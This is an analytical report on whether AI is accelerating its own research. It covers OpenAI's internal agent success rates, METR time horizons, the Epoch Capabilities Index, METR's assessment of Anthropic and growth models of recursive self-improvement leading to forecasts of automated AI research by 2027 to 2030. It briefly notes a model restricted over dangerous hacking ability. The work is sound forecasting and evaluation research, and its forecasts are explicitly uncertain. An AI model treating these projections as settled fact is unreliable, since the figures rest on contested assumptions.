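METR can pay several people to attempt the same task and time them. OpenAI can't easily do this with its researchers' everyday requests, so it estimates whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have taken. For the September report it used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts past sessions into categories. OpenAI grouped the tasks into bands by estimated human time and counted the successes in each band. It left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

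This method has at least two weaknesses. Wrong time estimates put tasks in the wrong bands, which mixes easy tasks with hard ones and makes success seem to depend less on length than it does. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably the ones where a test passed or a program ran, which is the kind of work agents have been trained on most. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

From January to July, success rates rose in most bands, but these figures include tasks on which a person helped. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from telling the agent where to find a file to supplying the idea that solved the problem.

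OpenAI reported how often agents finished a task without intervention in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two bands.

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These unaided success rates understate how useful the agents are. In the longer band, helped successes outnumbered unaided ones, so the total success rate was more than twice the unaided rate. The unaided rate still matters more for the argument about self-improvement, because each intervention takes a researcher's time.

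Success also varies widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The low figure is surprising because engineers can test and time such code. Agents therefore cannot always do work that a computer can check, even in programming.

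METR's formula from the time-horizon tests can turn the two bands into rough horizons. Tasks in the shorter band take about 2.8 hours on average and those in the longer band about 5.7 hours, if one takes the geometric middle of each. A curve through the two success rates gives these results:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

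The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, but in October it reduced them by only 37%. The agents had improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length and widened the gap between the two horizons.

The October figure for the 50% horizon lies inside the shorter band, so it is fairly reliable. The 80% horizon is three doublings below that band's lower limit, so a slightly different curve would change it a lot.

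### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

METR gives every model the same tasks, but researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. If 20% of the tasks in a band were monitoring and 80% were serving code, the success rates OpenAI found would give an overall rate of 36%. An equal split would raise the overall rate to 52%, even though the agents were no better at either kind of task. OpenAI's researchers delegated much more monitoring as the year went on, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% could be due to that shift.

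The bias can also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers hand over problems they would once have kept for themselves. If those problems are harder than older tasks of the same length, the agents' success rate rises more slowly than their ability. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a shift of this kind among individual users of OpenAI's Codex. The share who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold during the first half of 2026. Those users work outside OpenAI, but the company says its own researchers have also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks.

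The unaided success rate also depends on how closely people watch their agents. A researcher running one agent may correct it after five minutes, but the same researcher running four at once, which has become more common at OpenAI, may leave each alone for an hour. Some agents will then correct themselves, and the rate will rise without any change in the model.

OpenAI could measure these effects by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks, with the code and data restored to their March state. Any improvement would then come from the agents. This would take a lot of work, since someone would have to recreate each task and judge the results, but even a hundred tasks would help.

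### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The writer Ramez Naam compared the companies' internal figures with the horizons predicted from benchmarks. He started with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first every model scores close to zero, and later every model scores close to 100%. The ECI gets around this by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark as well as an ability for each model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

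$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

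The index has no natural unit, so a score of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work. Scores can be converted into hours by fitting a line between ECI score and the logarithm of METR time horizon, using models that have both. The line gives a horizon for a model that METR has not tested, or whose horizon is too long for METR's tasks to measure.

A small error in the slope of the line produces a large error in the estimated horizon. If the horizon doubled every five points, a model 20 points above the last well-measured one would have a horizon 16 times as long, but only ten times as long if each doubling took six points.

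### Naam's comparison

Naam finds that at an 80% success rate, the horizon predicted by benchmarks for a matching model is 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. Google's data come from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also compares both companies' figures with a reconstruction of the best models' horizon on September 1, which is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

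The internal horizons are 26.7 hours divided by these ratios. Multiplying them by 33 and 41 gives the predictions for the matching models.

| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Predicted for a matching model | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Predicted for the best models on September 1 | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

The 12-minute figure for OpenAI is fairly close to the 16 minutes derived from the two bands in October. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The bands show the same slow growth from March.

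But his choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger. The press reported that GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's newest tasks. OpenAI's October data imply a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, so if its researchers were using models about as good as Astra, the ratio at 50% is about 18. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's data doubled every five months, which is also not so far from METR's 3.6 months.

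Naam records three objections to the comparison: the ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks in the internal data may be impossible.

The conversion from the ECI is uncertain, but METR's own tests give a similar answer. If an 80% horizon is about a quarter of a 50% horizon, Astra's 50% horizon of a working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of ten hours. That is about 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's ratio of 33 is not an artifact of the ECI. The ratios of 133 and 177 depend on the 26.7-hour figure, which is harder to defend because it is well above what METR's tests suggest for Astra.

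Anthropic's lead, if it had one, could explain part of those larger ratios, because the best models on September 1 may have been Anthropic's. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal figure with a comparable model. Anthropic's internal agents could still be more reliable on real research than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not published the data that would show this. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing it and says OpenAI has set the standard.

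Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon substantially. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or give an agent a task without the permissions it needs. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. METR reviews its tasks and removes faulty ones, but nobody reviews a researcher's request in advance.

The October figures can be roughly corrected for impossible tasks. If 20% of the tasks in each band were impossible, agents succeeded on 57.5% of the possible ones in the shorter band and 44% in the longer. The 80% horizon would then be 44 minutes instead of 16, so even a large share of impossible tasks accounts for less than a threefold difference in the horizon.

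Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time may explain more of the gap. METR's times come from people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of a researcher who knows the code, the same task could count as four hours in METR's tests and one hour at OpenAI. Real requests are also vaguer than METR's instructions, and researchers can reject a result that would pass an automatic test.

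METR's chart seems right about the tasks it covers, though Naam concludes that it and similar charts are wrong. METR has long said that its agents do worse on messier work, and Kinniment and colleagues designed its November tests partly to narrow this gap. But Naam is right to criticize how people use the chart. A model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks still can't do a typical afternoon's work at OpenAI unsupervised with 80% reliability.

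### Code and experiments are not research progress

Anthropic has released less about its agents' success rates than about the amount of code they write. Its staff merged 2.5 times as much code per person per day at the end of 2025 as they had between 2021 and 2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

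Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much of the increase translates into research. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and the rest includes reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. A standard economic model combines the two kinds of work in the formula

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here *M* is the factor by which code increased, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *U* is the factor by which a researcher's total output increased. Kwa assumes that *β* was one half and that AI helps only with code. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

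In the model, code can replace other work to a moderate degree, but Kwa shows that the estimated rise in total output depends little on this assumption. If code is of little use without more planning, researchers will spend less time on it. They would then need agents that make coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their total output would rise 2.75-fold. If code easily replaces other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, so coding would need to be only 4.2 times as fast, and total output would rise 3.07-fold.

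The quality of the code makes more difference. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). If the same is true at Anthropic, an eightfold increase in lines would mean only about a 4.4-fold increase in tasks completed.

Computing power limits research too. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labor raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. The table shows how much of the eightfold increase remains at each stage if computing power stays the same.

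| Increase in | Every new line is as useful as an old one | 1.83 new lines do the work of one old line |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Overall pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Researchers also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had agents diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redo a project's whole statistical analysis for a single check. Agents may do such low-priority tasks 20 times as fast as people, which can inflate the measured gain in speed even if the tasks add little value. METR (2026) therefore asked survey respondents separately how much faster AI makes their tasks and how much more valuable it makes their work.

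People are also poor judges of their own speed. The developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain. They have far better tools and much more practice than the developers in METR's experiment had, but a survey still can't show how much of that gain is real.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone multiply the output of researchers at Anthropic by about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and Kwa chose one half for *β* to summarize what colleagues find reasonable. If researchers spent only a third of their time on code, an eightfold increase in code would double their output.

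Experiment counts are also hard to interpret. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably. The increase might reflect better research, or agents might have made it easy to test ideas that weren't very promising.

Such counts can miss disruptions to research, as happened at OpenAI the same month. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model had dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total use of computing power hardly changed, although much of the research on OpenAI's best model had stopped.

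### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence on whether the models themselves are improving faster would bear more directly on step 4 of the argument. Anthropic addressed this question in a risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic states that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version gives a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

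METR read both versions and used figures in the private one to calculate that a leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

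METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

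The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's comparison, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The last year's progress was therefore equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
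| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a chart that, with public models alone, is compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the newest internal models makes that explanation much harder to maintain and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

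METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would mean that some of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with those developers' models misleading. The first explanation would make the 1.9 less credible and the second would make it more credible, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

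The estimate is also limited because the index covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale with equal units applies to the index's points too.

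METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8-fold. This is close to the highest figure for the overall pace in Kwa's calculation, but both figures depend on guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

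EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Such evidence would be hard to get because no company would agree to the ideal experiment, which would have half its teams work without AI for six months.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasons either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it lists which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

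The hidden evidence seems to have changed minds, which suggests that it was strong. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

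METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders can evaluate this part of the assessment the least, although it matters most for judging whether a faster pace leads to further acceleration.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, while Mowshowitz would have liked fewer but accepts them in return for the access. Some of the missing information, such as how Anthropic divides its computing power between kinds of training, would probably help competitors. Success rates by length and kind of task would help them much less, and OpenAI has already published its own. If Anthropic published the same figures, anyone could check whether a company whose models improve twice as fast also has agents that finish more of its research without help.

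## Models of whether faster research feeds on itself

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as before, but the speed-up may stop there. Step 4 of the argument is that research will keep speeding up, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. No company has been through enough rounds of this loop to show where it leads, so economists and forecasters model it. They largely agree on how the loop works, but the outcome depends on a few numbers that are hard to measure, mainly how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much research depends on computing power.

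### Partial automation

Suppose AI does a share *s* of research work *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}}$$

This is the calculation behind the hypothetical six-month project, in which agents did about 60% of the work ten times as fast but the whole project ran only 2.2 times as fast.

| Share of work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
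|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Once agents are fast, speeding them up further gains little unless they can also do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. One parameter sets how much more AI research each chip yields as technology improves, and another sets how quickly the share of tasks only people can do shrinks. If a tenfold improvement in technology cuts that share from 40% to 13%, the maximum speed-up rises from 2.5 times to about 8 times. If the same improvement only lets existing agents do more research per chip, the maximum stays at 2.5 times.

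The formula somewhat understates the speed-up, because researchers can do more of the tasks that have become faster and rely less on the rest. It also describes only a single moment. To show whether one speed-up leads to another, a model has to include what the faster research produces.

### A growth model with two outcomes

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995 to describe innovation in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI and measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, *A* doubles. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700.

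In the model, *A* grows at the rate

$$g = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort helps and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

While people supply the effort, growth stays steady only if *R* keeps rising to offset the growing difficulty. Now suppose AI supplies all of it. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run about twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives

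$$g = c'A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c′* is another constant. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. Economists call *r* the return to research. In words, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort and also makes the next doubling harder, and progress speeds up if the effort grows more than the difficulty does.

If *λ* = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the length of the second depends on *β*. With a *β* of 0.5, progress becomes 1.4 times as hard while effort doubles, so the second doubling takes 8.5 months. With a *β* of 1.5, progress becomes 2.8 times as hard for the same increase in effort, so the second doubling takes 17 months.

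| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

With *r* = 2, five doublings take less than three years, and the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the formula must fail before then. With *r* = 2/3, the same five doublings take more than 11 years, even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an explosion in 1965, thought it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that he ignored diminishing returns.

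The model includes the number of AI researchers but not their ability. If better software also makes each researcher smarter, effort grows faster than *A*, and acceleration can happen at a lower *r*.

### Estimates of the return to research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the best-known case that *r* may be high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Eth and Davidson considered an AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They based their conclusion on evidence of how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms.

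A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden, adds the initial speed-up from deploying such systems and the distance to the limits of software. If only five doublings remained before those limits, even the fast case in the table would end after a 32-fold gain. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

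Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency triples each year and that effort, meaning staff and computing power together, triples too. This puts *r* at 1, the boundary between the two outcomes. But they list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training large models to tenfold for the whole process. If effort still triples, *r* would be 0.8 and 2.1, respectively. The existing data therefore don't show which side of the boundary AI research is on.

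People still supply much of the effort, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much research effort has to rise with each point on the ECI for acceleration to sustain itself. The calculation has three steps:

1. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training has added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.
2. With *r* = 1, doubling efficiency makes progress twice as hard. Research effort therefore has to double as well, just to keep the pace constant.
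3. So 4.5 points have to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under the model, switching to the newer version would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive for faster research to feed on itself. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, equivalent to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% per point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

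They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high, which supports the claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself. Their choice of *r* supports that claim less well, because if *r* were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the tools improved greatly, so the latest models may add more per point.

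### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need many chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example through better designs or small tests that predict the results of large ones.

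The table shows what happens if research labor grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, assuming both matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the growth condition:

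- Above 1, computing power isn't a lasting bottleneck, and *r* only has to exceed 1.
- At exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labor's weight in research. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used for Anthropic, gives labor a weight of 0.55, so *r* has to exceed 1.8.
- Below 1, an explosion requires progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

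In the middle case, with a moderate bottleneck, Greenblatt's weights and *r* = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Without the bottleneck, each doubling takes 29% less time.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over that period chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations.

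But the companies' best models also grew, and a test on a model near full size takes more chips each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. The same data thus support opposite conclusions about an explosion, depending on which measure is used.

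Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments a company can run each year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the factor by which it was wrong changed over time.

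Eth and Davidson had already answered the bottleneck objection: better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the loop could also speed up its own tests. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. If experiments have to keep up with the company's best model, the gains from better algorithms go into making that model more capable, and the company can run no more full-sized experiments than before. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

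Training time raises a similar problem, since a discovery doesn't affect the AI systems doing the research until a company trains a new model that uses it. A company can use efficiency gains to shorten a three-month training run, but then it can't use the same gains to make the model better.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI agents for the extra labor could make the experiment cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

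### From time horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a growth model of this kind to predict dates. Its early milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of its model found the date in three steps:

1. Choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need.
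2. Extend METR's trend to find how much effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a model with that horizon would take.
3. Simulate growth in chips, staff and AI's own contribution to research until effective compute reaches that level.

The required horizon is a guess and may be infinite. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. This is the main argument for expecting horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In the table, the horizon starts at 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months.

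| Required horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 23 months | 18 months |
| 100 working years | 49 months | 29 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

A small change in the pattern of doublings can therefore shift a forecast by years. Thomas Kwa, who helped create METR's time horizon, warned that the parameter controlling this pattern could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data for setting it. One of the model's developers replied that a plain exponential gave 2035 with his settings, but that the date also depended on other subjective choices.

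In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simpler model that, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), predicts when AI research will be almost fully automated. The model extrapolates how much AI speeds up research labor and doesn't use time horizons. If AI does a share *f* of the labor in negligible time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), the limiting case of the partial-automation formula. The forecast depends on how large *f* is today and how fast it is growing.

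Those numbers are hard to measure too. METR ran a new experiment on software developers and found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it considers an underestimate. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. A speed-up of 1.2 times implies that AI does 17% of the work, while the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported implies 75%.

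The AI Futures Project also moved away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate the speed-up in coding. They subtract 1 from it, since a factor of 1 means no gain, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses in August were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

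| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | June 2027 | September 2027 |

The full model can also start from time horizons or from company revenue, and all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took this as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the rest of the model. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing them.

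Their overall forecasts in August were much further apart. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### The forecasts after METR's report

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, their threshold for full automation of AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

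METR's estimate for Anthropic was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, and in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
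| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. It comes from keeping only the simulations that match an outcome the model gave less than a 4% chance. This assumes that an unlikely event occurred, when the model may instead be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They found that the date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that rules out many of the fastest ones.

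The other methods also rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. If that figure is correct, much of the reason for the new dates no longer holds.

Other forecasters also reacted to METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon. Their revisions add little independent evidence, since both were responding to the same estimate.

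Forecasts from before the report were more cautious. In METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) estimated the probability that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Anthropic's recent doubling of pace doesn't meet that condition, but it is faster than one would expect by 2026 given such low probabilities.

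For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Eleven interviews raised computing power as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected to need new concepts first. Company researchers see the newest systems, but some joined because they already believed in rapid progress. The sample isn't representative, as 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

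One company researcher suggested a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone and guessed that reaching it might take another five doublings. The press soon reported a horizon of about that length for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still aims to build its automated researcher only by 2028, so the milestone has turned out to be a poor sign that full automation has arrived.

### The trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index

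If the feedback loop is getting stronger, the best models should improve at an increasing rate. The ECI is convenient for checking this because the AI Futures Project's model treats it as a rescaled logarithm of effective compute. Steady exponential growth in effective compute then appears as a straight line, and a rising growth rate bends the line upwards.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's record. Epoch AI noted in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that this beat the earlier trend. A week later, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, so the result wasn't limited to one company.

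The AI Futures Project had put the index at 161 in mid-August. Over the next 12 weeks it rose to 174. At the old rate, it would have gained about three points in that time and taken almost a year to reach 174. But public scores depend on when models are released, and OpenAI was already using an internal version of Astra on August 1. If that version was as good as the one it later released, the best existing model improved by only about five points between then and November 9, compared with about four on the old trend. Fable 5.2 also existed before its release, so this comparison isn't exact either, but it shows how much of an apparent jump can come from release timing.

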